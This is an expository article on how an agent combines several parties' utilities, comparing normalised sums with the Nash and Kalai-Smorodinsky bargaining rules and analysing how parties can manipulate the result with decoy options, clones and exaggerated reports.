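# How parties manipulate an agent that combines their utilities, and which rules resist

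## How an agent combines the utilities of several parties

Preference aggregation is turning what several people or organizations want into one choice. An arbitrator does this when two firms cannot agree on a contract, and so does a trustee with several beneficiaries or an AI assistant that a household shares. The people or organizations the agent chooses for are its principals, or parties. The aggregator is the agent itself, or the rule it follows, and the menu is the list of options the aggregator treats as available.

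In economics, social choice theory studies rules for combining preferences, bargaining theory also considers what each party gets if talks fail, and mechanism design studies what self-interested parties will report once they know the rule. According to *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), the most common method in the social sciences, philosophy and AI development is to add up the parties' utilities and choose the option with the largest sum. The paper compares this with a "contractualist" alternative that multiplies the utilities. Both methods require numerical utilities, which the parties often supply or can influence.

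### Utility and its missing unit

A person's utilities, as the term is used here, are numbers assigned to outcomes so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected (probability-weighted average) number. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that such numbers exist if the person's preferences over lotteries meet a few conditions. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* lists independence among these conditions, which means that if one lottery is better than another, mixing the same chance of a third into both doesn't change which is better. Another condition, continuity, requires that when three lotteries run from best to worst, some mixture of the best and worst is better than the middle one and some other mixture is worse.

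Suppose Ana and Ben share an agent that has to pick one of four options. X suits Ana, Y suits Ben, M is a compromise and S is the status quo.

| Option | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.1 |
| M | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Y | 0.2 | 1 |
| S | 0 | 0 |

Ana's 0.6 for M means that she is indifferent between getting M for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of X and a 40% chance of S. Ben's 0.7 means that he is indifferent between getting M for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of Y and a 30% chance of S.

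These gambles do not determine where 0 and 1 fall on a party's utility scale. If the numbers uᵢ represent party i's preferences, then so do the numbers k·uᵢ + c for any positive k and any c, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit record the same temperatures. Utilities alone therefore do not make comparisons between people meaningful. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives the example that one cannot claim the difference in utility between coffee and tea for Alice is twice the difference between beer and vodka for Bob.

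When an agent adds utilities, the arbitrary zero of each party's scale doesn't affect which option wins, because adding a constant to Ben's numbers raises every option's total equally. The arbitrary unit can change the winner. With the numbers in the table, the sums are 1.1 for X, 1.3 for M, 1.2 for Y and 0 for S, so M wins. Multiplying Ben's numbers by ten leaves his preferences unchanged, but Y then wins with 10.2 against 7.6 for M. Doubling Ana's numbers instead makes X win with 2.1 against 1.9 for M. Adding utilities therefore requires a common scale that the preferences themselves don't provide.

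John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 shows how far general principles can go towards supplying one. Suppose that every party meets the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, that the aggregator's own ranking of prospects meets them too, and that the aggregator ranks one prospect at least as high as another whenever every party does. Then the aggregator's utility U for an option a must be a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, plus a constant:

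U(a) = w₁u₁(a) + w₂u₂(a) + … + wₙuₙ(a) + c

If the aggregator also strictly prefers a prospect that some party prefers and no party opposes, every weight is positive. The theorem does not determine the size of the weights. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, note that an aggregator could almost ignore a party whose tastes it considers bad, or favour one whose preferences differ sharply from everybody else's, and still satisfy Harsanyi's conditions. On the scales in the table, M has the largest weighted sum when Ana's weight is between 0.75 and 1.5 times Ben's. The aggregator chooses X above that range and Y below it.

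### Three normalisations

A normalisation fixes the unit of each party's utilities by making some statistic of them equal to 1. Below, maxᵢ, minᵢ and meanᵢ are the highest, lowest and average utility that party i attaches to an option on the menu, and m is the number of options.

Range normalisation sets each party's worst option to 0 and its best to 1:

rᵢ(a) = (uᵢ(a) − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

Relative utilitarianism chooses the option with the largest sum of these numbers. Ana's and Ben's utilities already run from 0 to 1, so range normalisation leaves the sums above at 1.1, 1.3, 1.2 and 0. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* interprets the divisor as the utility that a party would give up to take control of a decision from its worst enemy.

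Mean-max normalisation divides by the distance from the average option to the best one:

vᵢ(a) = uᵢ(a) / (maxᵢ − meanᵢ)

The divisor is the utility a party would gain by getting its favourite option instead of a random draw from the menu. Ana and Ben each have a mean utility of 0.45 across the menu and a utility of 1 for their favourite, so the divisor is 0.55 for both and M still wins.

Variance normalisation divides by the standard deviation σᵢ, where

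σᵢ² = [(uᵢ(a₁) − meanᵢ)² + … + (uᵢ(aₘ) − meanᵢ)²] / m

Ana's utilities have a standard deviation of 0.384 and Ben's have one of 0.415, so variance normalisation scales his down slightly relative to hers. M again comes first, with 3.25 against 2.93 for Y and 2.84 for X. A party that values all options equally would have a divisor of zero under any of the three methods. The aggregator can leave that party's utilities unchanged, since they add the same amount to every option's total.

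People disagree about which of these is fairest. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* tentatively favours variance normalisation because it follows from reasonable axioms under two readings of the idea that every view should have an equal say. The paper mostly discusses a person who is unsure between moral theories, but the formal problem is the same. It also distinguishes narrow methods, which recompute the divisor for each menu, from broad ones, which compute it once over all the menus that the decision-maker might face. The formulas above are narrow, and any narrow method can produce a cycle, in which the agent chooses A over B, B over C and C over A in three separate decisions. Broad methods avoid this, but they require the agent to have an idea of how today's options compare with every option it might ever meet, which it seldom will.

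Dhillon and Mertens (1999) gave an axiomatic argument for range normalisation in *Relative Utilitarianism*. They weakened the axioms behind Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, applied them to preferences over lotteries, and found that the only rule satisfying them all is to normalise each party's utilities between 0 and 1 and then add them. This rule violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that the ranking of two options should not depend on which other options are available.

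Börgers and Choo later reached the same rule by a simpler route. They look at the rate at which the aggregator trades one party's chance of its best option, in place of its worst, against another party's. Apart from a requirement to respect unanimous preferences, they impose three axioms:

- *Separability:* the rate between two parties depends only on the preferences of those two.
- *Invariance:* the rate stays the same when the only change concerns redundant options, meaning options that every party regards as equivalent to some lottery over the others.
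- *Anonymity:* the aggregator treats all parties alike.

Together, these axioms force the rate to be 1, so an extra percentage point of X in place of S for Ana counts as much as an extra percentage point of Y in place of S for Ben. The proof requires at least three parties and more than six times as many options as parties, so it does not cover Ana and Ben's case. It also excludes some combinations of preferences, such as those in which two parties want exactly the same thing. Börgers and Choo present the axioms as a possible description of how a planner behaves, without claiming that planners ought to behave that way.

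### Two bargaining rules

Bargaining theory deals with the missing unit differently, by measuring each party's gain from the threat point (or disagreement point), the utilities d₁, …, dₙ that the parties are taken to receive if they reach no agreement. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) surveys the model that John Nash published in 1950, in which a bargaining problem consists of the threat point and the set of all utility combinations that the parties could reach by agreement. Agreements may be lotteries, so the set also contains every mixture of its members. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome helps one party without hurting another, and the efficient outcomes form the frontier of the set. With S as the threat point, Ana and Ben's frontier consists of two straight lines, from Y to M and from M to X.

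The Nash rule chooses the outcome that maximises the product of the gains,

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ),

among outcomes that leave no party below its threat point. For Ana and Ben the products are 0.1 for X, 0.42 for M and 0.2 for Y. No lottery beats 0.42, so the rule picks M.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky characterised in 1975, also uses the most that each party could hope for. Let bᵢ be party i's highest utility in any agreement that leaves nobody below the threat point. The rule chooses the efficient outcome at which the fraction

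(uᵢ − dᵢ) / (bᵢ − dᵢ)

is the same for every party. Ana and Ben could each hope for 1. At M Ana gets 60% of her largest possible gain and Ben gets 70% of his, so the rule moves some probability towards X. A lottery with a 0.9 chance of M and a 0.1 chance of X gives Ana 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64 and Ben 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64. An agent that cannot randomise has no way to equalise the fractions exactly. The closest it can come is M, where the smaller of the two fractions is 0.6, against 0.1 at X and 0.2 at Y.

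Both rules are efficient, treat parties in symmetric positions alike and satisfy scale invariance, which means that changing the zero or unit of a party's utility scale does not change the agreement. If Ben's numbers grow tenfold, every product in the Nash calculation grows tenfold and M still has the largest, while his fractions in the Kalai-Smorodinsky calculation stay the same. The rules differ on a fourth axiom. Nash required that if the set of possible agreements shrinks but still contains the old choice, the choice should stand. Kalai and Smorodinsky objected to this and required instead that a party should not lose when the set grows in a way that leaves the highest utility each other party could get unchanged. Each rule is the only one that satisfies its four axioms.

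Scale invariance covers only changes in utility that leave preferences over gambles the same, and the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both respond to attitudes to risk. Kıbrıs gives the example of a country negotiating with the European Union over a tariff t between 0 and 1. The Union wants a low tariff and the country wants a high one. If their utilities are 1 − t and t, both rules set the tariff at 1/2. If the country is more averse to risk, with utility √t, it still prefers higher tariffs to lower ones, but it gets a tariff of only 1/3 under the Nash rule and 0.38 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule.

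### Effective weight

Rules that add, multiply or equalise utilities can all be compared by the effective weight they give each party. A party's effective weight is the multiplier on its utility in the weighted sum that the rule's choice maximises. This is the Harsanyi weight that the rule gives the party in practice, whether or not anyone chose it. Only the ratio between the parties' weights matters, because doubling all of them doesn't change which option maximises the sum.

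A normalised sum multiplies each party's utilities by an effective weight, which is one over the normalising factor. The weight is 1 / (maxᵢ − minᵢ) under range normalisation, 1 / (maxᵢ − meanᵢ) under mean-max normalisation and 1 / σᵢ under variance normalisation. Parties whose utilities are more spread out on the given scale therefore get smaller weights.

Under the Nash rule, a party's effective weight is one over its gain above the threat point. The rule maximises the product of the parties' gains, which is equivalent to maximising the sum of their logarithms, ln(uᵢ − dᵢ). A small change Δuᵢ in party i's utility changes this sum by about Δuᵢ / (uᵢ − dᵢ). At the Nash outcome, no small feasible move makes the sum of Δuᵢ / (uᵢ − dᵢ) over all parties positive. The same holds for large moves because the set of agreements includes all mixtures. The outcome therefore maximises the weighted sum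 of utilities with weights wᵢ = 1 / (uᵢ − dᵢ). On a smooth frontier, this amounts to the first-order condition in *The Nash bargaining solution*, which sets the ratio of the parties' utilities equal to the ratio of their marginal utilities.

At M, Ana's weight is 1/0.6 = 1.67 and Ben's is 1/0.7 = 1.43. Each party's weighted gain is therefore 1, and the weighted sum is 2, against 1.81 at X and 1.76 at Y. Salamanca Lugo, in *A Note on the Free Disposal Assumption and the Egalitarian Solutions*, cites a result of Harsanyi and Roger Myerson that the Nash outcome is the only efficient one for which a single set of weights both equalises the weighted gains and maximises their sum. Lloyd Shapley had turned the same idea into a general principle by 1969. *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights, and implementation of the Nash bargaining solution* reports that he held an outcome to be acceptable only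 if some rescaling of the utilities makes it both equitable and efficient. The weights matter for manipulation because, under the Nash rule, a party that appears to gain little from an agreement receives a large weight.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule has no such formula, so its weights must be calculated from the slope of the frontier at the chosen point. From M to X, Ana gains 0.4 and Ben loses 0.6, so the weighted sum stays the same only if her weight is 1.5 times his.

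| Rule | Ana's weight divided by Ben's | Choice | Payoffs (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, range-normalised | 1 | M | 0.6, 0.7 |
| Sum, mean-max | 1 | M | 0.6, 0.7 |
| Sum, variance-normalised | 1.08 | M | 0.6, 0.7 |
| Nash | 1.17 | M | 0.6, 0.7 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 1.5 | 0.9 M, 0.1 X | 0.64, 0.64 |

Effective weights can mislead when the frontier has a flat stretch. At a ratio of 1.5, M, X and every lottery between them have the same weighted sum, so the outcome could move from M to X without any change in the weights, even though Ana's payoff would rise from 0.6 to 1 and Ben's would fall from 0.7 to 0.1. The same problem arises under the Nash rule when two people divide $100 and value each dollar equally. If neither gets anything without a deal, they receive $50 each. If one of them has a fallback worth $40, the rule gives that person $70 and the other $30. Both gain $30 over their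 fallbacks, so their weights are still equal, although one person now gets $20 more and the other $20 less. Judging a rule therefore requires looking at the payoffs as well as the weights.

At a corner such as M, by contrast, any ratio between 0.75 and 1.5 produces the same choice, so a party can gain a lot of weight without changing the outcome.

### What a party can tamper with

All of these calculations use the same three inputs: the menu of options, each party's reported utilities, and the threat point. A party may be able to add options to the menu or remove them. It reports its utilities either by stating them or through behaviour from which the agent infers them. It can sometimes move the threat point by improving its own fallback or by making disagreement worse for the others.

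Rules differ in how much they depend on each input. A plain sum does not depend on the threat point, as Kıbrıs notes, so it may leave a party worse off than it would be with no agreement. The Nash rule depends directly on the threat point, but removing an unchosen option does not change its choice. In Ana and Ben's case, S is both the threat point and the worst option on the menu for both of them, so it sets the bottom of the range. Changing S can therefore affect a range-normalised sum through the menu, even though that sum does not include the threat point.

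Mechanism design has two main standards for truthful reporting. Write f for the rule, uᵢ for party i's true utilities, uᵢ′ for any false report and u₋ᵢ for the reports of everybody else. A rule is strategy-proof if no party can ever gain by a false report, whatever the others report:

uᵢ(f(uᵢ, u₋ᵢ)) ≥ uᵢ(f(uᵢ′, u₋ᵢ)) for every i, uᵢ, uᵢ′ and u₋ᵢ

A rule fails the standard if a party can gain by lying, even for only one combination of the other parties' reports. Impossibility theorems show that most rules one would want to use fail it.

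A rule is Bayesian incentive-compatible if each party does best on average by reporting truthfully, given its beliefs about the others and assuming they report truthfully too. The inequality then has to hold only for expected utilities. Ana may not know whether Ben's utility for M is 0.7 or 0.3. A lie could help her in the first case and hurt her more in the second, so that she does better on average by telling the truth. This weaker standard depends on what the parties believe. If Ana has seen Ben's report or knows him well, she can tell which case she is in and lie only when it helps her.

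## Choosing the list of options: decoys and clones

The menu is often the easiest of the three inputs to change, because proposing an option takes little effort and requires no lie. In this section, Ana and Ben report their utilities honestly and the threat point stays at S, so that only the menu changes. A decoy is an option that someone adds to change the choice among the others, not to have the agent choose it. A clone is an added option that every party values exactly as it values an existing one.

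### How an unwanted option changes the choice

Suppose Ana proposes an option D, worth 0 to her and −1 to Ben. She is indifferent between D and the status quo, and Ben would much rather have the status quo. Adding D widens the range of Ben's utilities from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 1, so range normalisation halves every difference between them.

| Option | Ana | Ben before D | Ben after D | Sum before D | Sum after D |
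|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 1.55 |
| M | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 1.3 | 1.45 |
| Y | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |

D comes last, yet X now beats M. Moving from X to M lowers Ana's utility by 0.4. On the normalised scale, the same move used to raise Ben's utility by 0.6, but now raises it by only 0.3. Ana's effective weight is now twice Ben's, and X beats M whenever that ratio is above 1.5. The switch from M to X raises her utility from 0.6 to 1 and lowers his from 0.7 to 0.1. Adding any option worth 0 to Ana and less than −0.5 to Ben would also have made X win.

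An option that Ben loves can hurt him in the same way. If E is worth 0 to Ana and 1.1 to Ben, his range grows to 1.1 and his weight falls by 9%, but M still wins. If E is worth 1.6 to him instead, the sums become 1.06 for X, 1.04 for M, 1 for E and 0.83 for Y, so X wins again. Ana therefore has a reason to list an option that Ben values highly but will not get, and Ben has a reason to keep it off.

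Variance normalisation fails against D too. With five options, Ana's standard deviation is 0.388 and Ben's is 0.689, and X wins with 2.72 against 2.56 for M and 1.97 for Y. Mean-max normalisation resists this decoy because D also lowers Ana's average, which reduces her weight. The ratio of her weight to Ben's rises only to 1.31. She can raise it above 1.5 by proposing a worse option, such as one that Ben rates at −2.

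The Nash rule still selects M. D leaves Ben below his threat point, and replacing D with S in any lottery would leave both parties at least as well off, so the largest product of gains is still 0.42. D does not affect the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule either, since that rule uses the best outcome each party could get, not the worst.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule instead rewards the opposite decoy. Suppose Ben proposes E, worth 0 to Ana and 1.1 to him. His largest possible gain is now 1.1, so the rule picks the efficient outcome at which his gain is 1.1 times Ana's. On the line from M to X, Ben's utility is 1.6 − 1.5u, where u is Ana's. Setting this equal to 1.1u gives u = 1.6/2.6, so the payoffs move from (0.64, 0.64) to about (0.615, 0.677). The agent lowers the chance of X from 10% to about 4% and gives the rest to M, while E gets no probability. If E were worth about 1.17 to Ben, the rule would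 choose M for certain, with payoffs of 0.6 and 0.7. Above that value, E starts to receive some probability and is no longer only a decoy.

Ben gains because the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule satisfies monotonicity, an axiom meant to protect a party from losing when only its own prospects improve. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proposed it in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* to replace Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives. The range-normalised sum doesn't protect parties in this way, as the version of E worth 1.6 shows. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, extended the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule to more than two parties. One of his axioms requires independence of irrelevant alternatives "other than ideal point", where the ideal point is the list of each party's highest attainable utilities. This axiom applies to D, which leaves the ideal point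 unchanged, but not to E, which moves it.

### Clones

Copying an existing option cannot change a party's highest or lowest utility, so it has no effect under range normalisation. It does change averages, including the mean-max divisor, which is a party's average shortfall from its favourite option. Ana's shortfalls are 0 for X, 0.4 for M, 0.8 for Y and 1 for S, and Ben's, in the same order, are 0.9, 0.3, 0 and 1. Each party's shortfalls add up to 2.2.

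Now Ben adds one copy of Y, which raises Ana's total by 0.8 and leaves his own unchanged. The ratio of her weight to his drops to 2.2/3 = 0.73, just below the 0.75 at which M and Y tie, so Y wins with 2.61 against 2.59. Ben might add such a copy by proposing the same plan with a different departure time. Ana can retaliate with copies of X, and two of them would have made X win if Ben had added nothing. Under variance normalisation, the copy of Y instead raises Ana's relative weight from 1.08 to 1.21, and M still wins.

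Another way to lengthen the list of options is to split a circumstance into several that differ only in ways nobody cares about. An agent often chooses a plan, which sets out what it will do after each signal it might observe. Two signals are equivalent if every course of action after one has a counterpart after the other that each party values equally. A normalisation passes the test of weak irrelevance if, when two equivalent signals are the only possible ones, ruling one out leaves the combined ranking unchanged. It passes strong irrelevance if the same holds when a further signal is possible.

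The table below gives the results of these tests for the three normalisations used so far and two others. Min-mean normalisation divides a party's utilities by the gap between its average option and its worst. Mean-difference normalisation divides them by the average gap between two options drawn at random.

| Normalisation | Ignores clones | Weak irrelevance | Strong irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
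| Range | yes | yes | yes |
| Mean-max | no | yes | yes |
| Min-mean | no | yes | yes |
| Mean-difference | no | no | no |
| Variance | no | yes | no |

Under variance normalisation, a party can gain weight by having the agent describe that party's concerns in finer detail. The highest, lowest and mean utility across plans are weighted averages of the corresponding values after each signal, so splitting one signal into two equivalent ones leaves them unchanged. The standard deviation is not such an average, so splitting can change it. For example, an agent might face, with equal probability, either a yes-or-no question that matters only to Ana or one that matters only to Ben. The right answer is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Over the four possible plans, each party has a standard deviation of 0.25. If someone tosses a coin before Ben's question, the agent can plan one answer for heads and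 another for tails. The extra plans lower Ben's standard deviation to 0.177 and raise his weight by 41%, although nobody cares about the coin. With sixteen equally likely, irrelevant signals instead of the coin, his weight would be four times its original value.

Random-dictator normalisation works like mean-max, but its baseline is the favourite of a randomly drawn party rather than a randomly drawn option. Each party's divisor is the utility of its own favourite minus its expected utility from this draw. The draw is worth (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6 to Ana and (0.1 + 1)/2 = 0.55 to Ben, so their divisors are 0.4 and 0.45. M wins with 3.06, against 2.72 for both X and Y. Adding copies of Y doesn't change the divisors, and neither does adding D or any other option that is nobody's favourite.

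Ben can still attack this baseline by proposing a new favourite. Suppose he adds F, which is worth 1.01 to him, barely more than Y, and −1 to Ana. He would now pick F as dictator, so the draw becomes worth 0 to Ana, her divisor rises to 1, and the ratio of her weight to Ben's falls to about 0.46. Ben gains because Y now wins with 2.40, against 2.14 for M and 1.22 for F.

The method also favours parties who agree with one another. If nine of ten parties share a favourite option, the tenth prefers another, and each party rates its favourite at 1 and the other option at 0, the draw leaves each of the nine 0.1 short of its maximum and the tenth 0.9 short. Each of the nine then gets nine times the tenth party's weight, in addition to the majority's advantage in numbers.

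### Is some dependence on the menu unavoidable?

The Nash rule resists decoys because it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, the axiom that separates it from the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. Under this axiom, the choice stays the same if the set of agreements shrinks but still contains that choice. It follows that adding an option can change the choice only if the new choice uses that option. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, defended the axiom by imagining two rational people who would settle on a certain bargain if a large set of agreements were available. They should be willing to agree beforehand to consider only bargains in a smaller set that contains this one, since they give up nothing they would have used, and that agreement reduces their problem to the smaller set.

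Each of the two bargaining rules is the only one that satisfies its axioms, so a designer who keeps the three axioms they share has to choose between independence and monotonicity. *Bargaining and Justice* (1985), which asks what rational bargaining implies for principles of justice, argues against independence.

Menu dependence is often defended as unavoidable if a rule is to take strength of preference into account. Dhillon and Mertens start from this argument. To establish that one person prefers x to y more strongly than another prefers y to x, we have to know how both people rank x and y against other options. Their version of the independence axiom therefore allows social preferences to reflect differences in intensity. It requires independence only for redundant options, meaning those for which some lottery over the other options gives every party the same utility. Clones are redundant,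 but D isn't, because no lottery over X, M, Y and S would bring Ben's utility down to −1.

Peitler and Schlag (2023), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, support the argument with an example borrowed from Pearce. Four of five children prefer x, which gives them 1,001 toys each, to y, which gives them 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness that y would cure but x would not. If x and y are the only options, range normalisation gives x a score of 4 and y a score of 1. Now add four options, in each of which a different one of the healthy children dies. If every child rates y at 0.999 on a scale from their own death to their best outcome, y scores 4.995 and x still scores 4, so the longer list leads to a much better decision.

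But the arithmetic is the same as in Ana's attack. A terrible extra option stretches one person's range and shrinks the weight of that person's other preferences. We approve of this in the children's case because the extra options show how little one toy matters. Adding D doesn't show that Ben cares little about the difference between X and M, and he might care about it as much as anyone could. A rule that receives only a table of utilities cannot distinguish the two cases.

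Peitler and Schlag also separate two conditions that people often confuse. Arrow's independence axiom requires that the ranking of options on the menu not depend on preferences over options outside it. Menu independence requires that removing options from the menu not change the ranking of those that remain. They regard Nash's axiom as a case of menu independence. They prove that no rule can satisfy both conditions if it also treats the parties alike, respects unanimous preferences and ranks lotteries by expected utility.

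They relax one of the two conditions for options that are not "comparable". An option is comparable if each party is indifferent between it and some lottery over the other options, and the lottery can differ between parties. M is comparable because Ana is indifferent between M and a 60% chance of X, and Ben between M and a 70% chance of Y, with S otherwise in both lotteries. M isn't redundant, because a single lottery worth 0.6 to Ana and 0.7 to Ben would need chances of X and Y that add up to 1.12. Relaxing menu independence leads to a sum of utilities normalised over the menu, while relaxing Arrow's condition leads to a sum normalised over all possible options, including those not on the menu. Both proofs assume at least 2n + 4 possible options for n parties, so Ana and Ben would need at least eight.

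The Nash rule escapes the impossibility because it doesn't rank lotteries by expected utility. A coin toss between X and Y gives Ana 0.6 and Ben 0.55, a product of 0.33, while X alone has a product of 0.1 and Y alone 0.2. The rule therefore ranks the coin toss above both X and Y, which is impossible when ranking by expected utility. Peitler and Schlag consider this irrational, but someone who thinks a coin toss between two lopsided options can be fairer than imposing either one won't be troubled by it.

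Defenders of menu dependence are right that comparing the strength of two people's preferences requires some reference beyond the two options in dispute. But that reference need not be a list that the parties can edit. The Nash rule uses the threat point, which a party may be able to move by other means, and a normalised sum can use a list drawn up in advance. Peitler and Schlag see no harm in menu dependence in bargaining, since what is fair can depend on which options are available. Their view is reasonable when circumstances fix the menu, but much weaker when the people who stand to gain can add to it.

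### Protecting the menu

The most direct protection is to compute each party's range over a fixed reference set. If that set is X, M, Y and S, the agent can still consider D, E or a copy of Y, but none of them affects the weights. The difficulty is deciding what goes into the set, and a pricing example in Peitler and Schlag's paper illustrates how much depends on that choice. A monopolist with no production costs sells to two equally large groups, one more sensitive to price than the other. A regulator must decide whether to let it charge them different prices. With separate prices, the sensitive group pays $20 and gets a consumer surplus (the value buyers receive beyond what they pay) of $10,000, while the other group pays $35 and gets $61,250. With a single price, both groups pay $30, and the sensitive group gets $2,500 and the other $80,000.

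Adding up the dollars favours the single price, by $82,500 to $71,250. Normalising over the two policies produces a tie, since each group scores 1 under one policy and 0 under the other. Peitler and Schlag recommend normalising over every price the firm could charge, from zero upwards, and on that scale separate prices win by 0.5 to 0.39. They criticise an earlier theory, by Sprumont, for leaving the reference set to the planner, who could handpick it to justify nearly any decision. Their own theory uses the set of all possible options, but somebody still has to decide what is possible. If the set includes a remote disaster that Ana rates at −4 and Ben at −9, her weight is twice his and X wins. If both rate it at −4, M wins. Fixing the set before any dispute arises helps, because neither party then knows which entries will favour it.

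For rules based on means or variances, the agent can fix a probability for each option instead of counting all options equally. If it recognises a copy of Y, the copy shares Y's probability and leaves the means and variances unchanged. Fixed probabilities also weaken decoys. If D gets a probability of 1% and the four original options share the rest, the ratio of Ana's weight to Ben's under variance normalisation rises only from 1.08 to 1.14. Ana can compensate by making D worse, and X wins again when D's utility for Ben is −4. Fixed probabilities don't affect range normalisation, which uses the highest and lowest utilities however unlikely they are. An agent with too many options to list can also estimate means and variances from a random sample, but the sample might easily miss the best and worst options, which range normalisation needs.

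Alternatively, the agent can remove any option that leaves some party below its threat point before it computes the weights. Peitler and Schlag do this in their model of wage bargaining, where the menu contains only the outside option and wages that both sides find at least as good. Rachmilevitch, in a paper comparing bargaining rules, uses a corresponding axiom called independence of non-individually-rational alternatives. This screen removes both D and F. Removing only dominated options, those for which another option is at least as good for every party and better for at least one, would remove D but not F, which is Ben's favourite. Neither screen removes E or a copy of Y. Ana finds E no worse than the status quo, so E stays on the list, and if Ben values it at 1.6, it still makes X win under range normalisation. A party that can move the threat point can also change which options the first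 screen removes.

The remaining remedy is to control who may nominate options. Capping the number of nominations doesn't help much, since Ana needed only one decoy. Requiring parties to prefer their nominees to the status quo doesn't help much either, because she could make D worth 0.01 to herself. Research on elections suggests that withdrawals also cause problems. In *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (1998) call a voting procedure candidate stable if no losing candidate can change the winner by dropping out when everyone else runs. They prove that with three or more candidates, any procedure that is candidate stable and always elects a unanimous favourite must be dictatorial.

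One of their examples has three candidates and three voters. The first voter ranks the candidates a, b, c; the second ranks them b, c, a; and the third ranks them c, a, b. They first vote between a and b, and then between the winner and c. A majority prefers c to a, so the first voter, foreseeing that a would lose the final round, supports b instead, and b wins. If c withdraws, a beats b by two votes to one. A candidate c who prefers a to b therefore does better by not running, although c loses either way.

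Letting candidates decide whether to run can elect someone whom every voter ranks below a candidate who stayed out. In an example from Dutta and colleagues, three voters rank four candidates, from best to worst, as (c, d, a, b), (d, a, b, c) and (b, c, d, a). Suppose the voters think ahead, and they vote on c against a, then the winner against b, then that winner against d. If all four candidates run, c wins. If d stays out, a wins. So if candidate d prefers a to c, d will stay out, even though all three voters prefer d to a.

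The theorem covers procedures that use only rankings and elect a single winner. It does not apply to the Nash rule, which uses numerical utilities and a threat point and can choose lotteries. Under the Nash rule, dropping an unchosen option also changes nothing. But if an agent decides by a ranking-based vote and lets each party nominate or withdraw its own options, no non-dictatorial voting procedure can fully prevent the parties from using those choices to manipulate the result. Such an agent would do better to take its list from someone with no stake in the result, and to make nominations final before the parties learn what the others have proposed.

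## Setting a common scale: exaggerated reports under summing rules

Even with the menu fixed at X, M, Y and S, a party can change the agent's choice by misreporting its utilities. Under a rule that adds up the reports, the party can inflate its whole scale or misstate how much it values each option relative to the others.

### Inflating the scale

Under a plain sum, Ben can make Y win by multiplying all his numbers by ten, which doesn't misstate his preferences. Ana can respond by multiplying hers by twenty, which makes X win with 21 against 19 for M and 14 for Y. This race has no natural end because, whatever the totals are, at least one of them isn't getting their favourite option and could get it by reporting larger numbers.

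A cap stops parties from reporting ever larger numbers. If reports must lie between 0 and 100, each party has a reason to stretch its scale until its best option is at 100 and its worst at 0, which amounts to range normalisation. Normalising the reports directly makes the cap unnecessary. If Ben multiplies his numbers by ten, his range, his standard deviation and the distance from his average option to his best all grow tenfold, so dividing by any of them cancels the inflation.

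Ben can still misreport the shape of his preferences. He reports four numbers, and normalisation fixes the zero and the unit, which leaves him two to choose. If he puts Y at 1 and S at 0, those two are his ratings of X and M. Rating M at 0.5 instead of 0.7 misstates which gambles he would accept in place of M. The agent can't observe this directly, and if it asks him about such gambles, he can give answers that fit the lie.

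### Distorting the shape

The table shows the effects of a few such lies under range normalisation. Each party reports honestly unless the first column indicates otherwise, and the payoffs are true utilities.

| Reports | X | M | Y | Choice | Payoffs (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | M | 0.6, 0.7 |
| Ben rates M at 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | Y | 0.2, 1 |
| Ana rates M at 0.3 and Y at 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | X | 1, 0.1 |
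| Both of these lies | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | X | 1, 0.1 |
| Both lies, and Ben rates X at 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | X or Y | 0.6, 0.55 |

Any rating of M below 0.6 would have worked for Ben. Ana has to lie about both M and Y, because lowering only her rating of M would make Y win, and she likes Y less than M. She needs to rate M below 0.4 and Y below 0.1.

If both tell these lies, X still wins. Ben can then also lower his report for X from 0.1 to 0, which ties X with Y. A coin flip between them gives Ana an expected utility of 0.6 and Ben 0.55. Honest reports would have given them 0.6 and 0.7, so the lies leave Ben worse off and Ana no better off.

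In an equilibrium, neither party could gain by changing only its own report. The reports in the last row aren't an equilibrium, because Ben could gain by overrating M. If he rates it at 1, level with Y, M wins with 1.3 and he gets 0.7. Ana can't improve on this, since X can now total at most 1 and both M and Y total at least 1. The most she can arrange is a three-way tie, which is worth 0.6 to her, the same as M. Exaggeration can therefore help a compromise win as well as prevent it from winning.

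Mean-max normalisation allows another lie. Suppose Ben claims to like the status quo, S, as much as Y. His average rating rises from 0.45 to 0.7, his divisor shrinks from 0.55 to 0.3, and his weight nearly doubles. Y then wins with 3.70 to M's 3.42. S gets only 3.33 because Ana gives it nothing, so Ben runs little risk of ending up with it. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* rejects mean-max normalisation partly because it favours people who find most options nearly ideal and a few terrible over people with the reverse pattern. A liar can imitate the favoured pattern by praising options that have no chance of winning.

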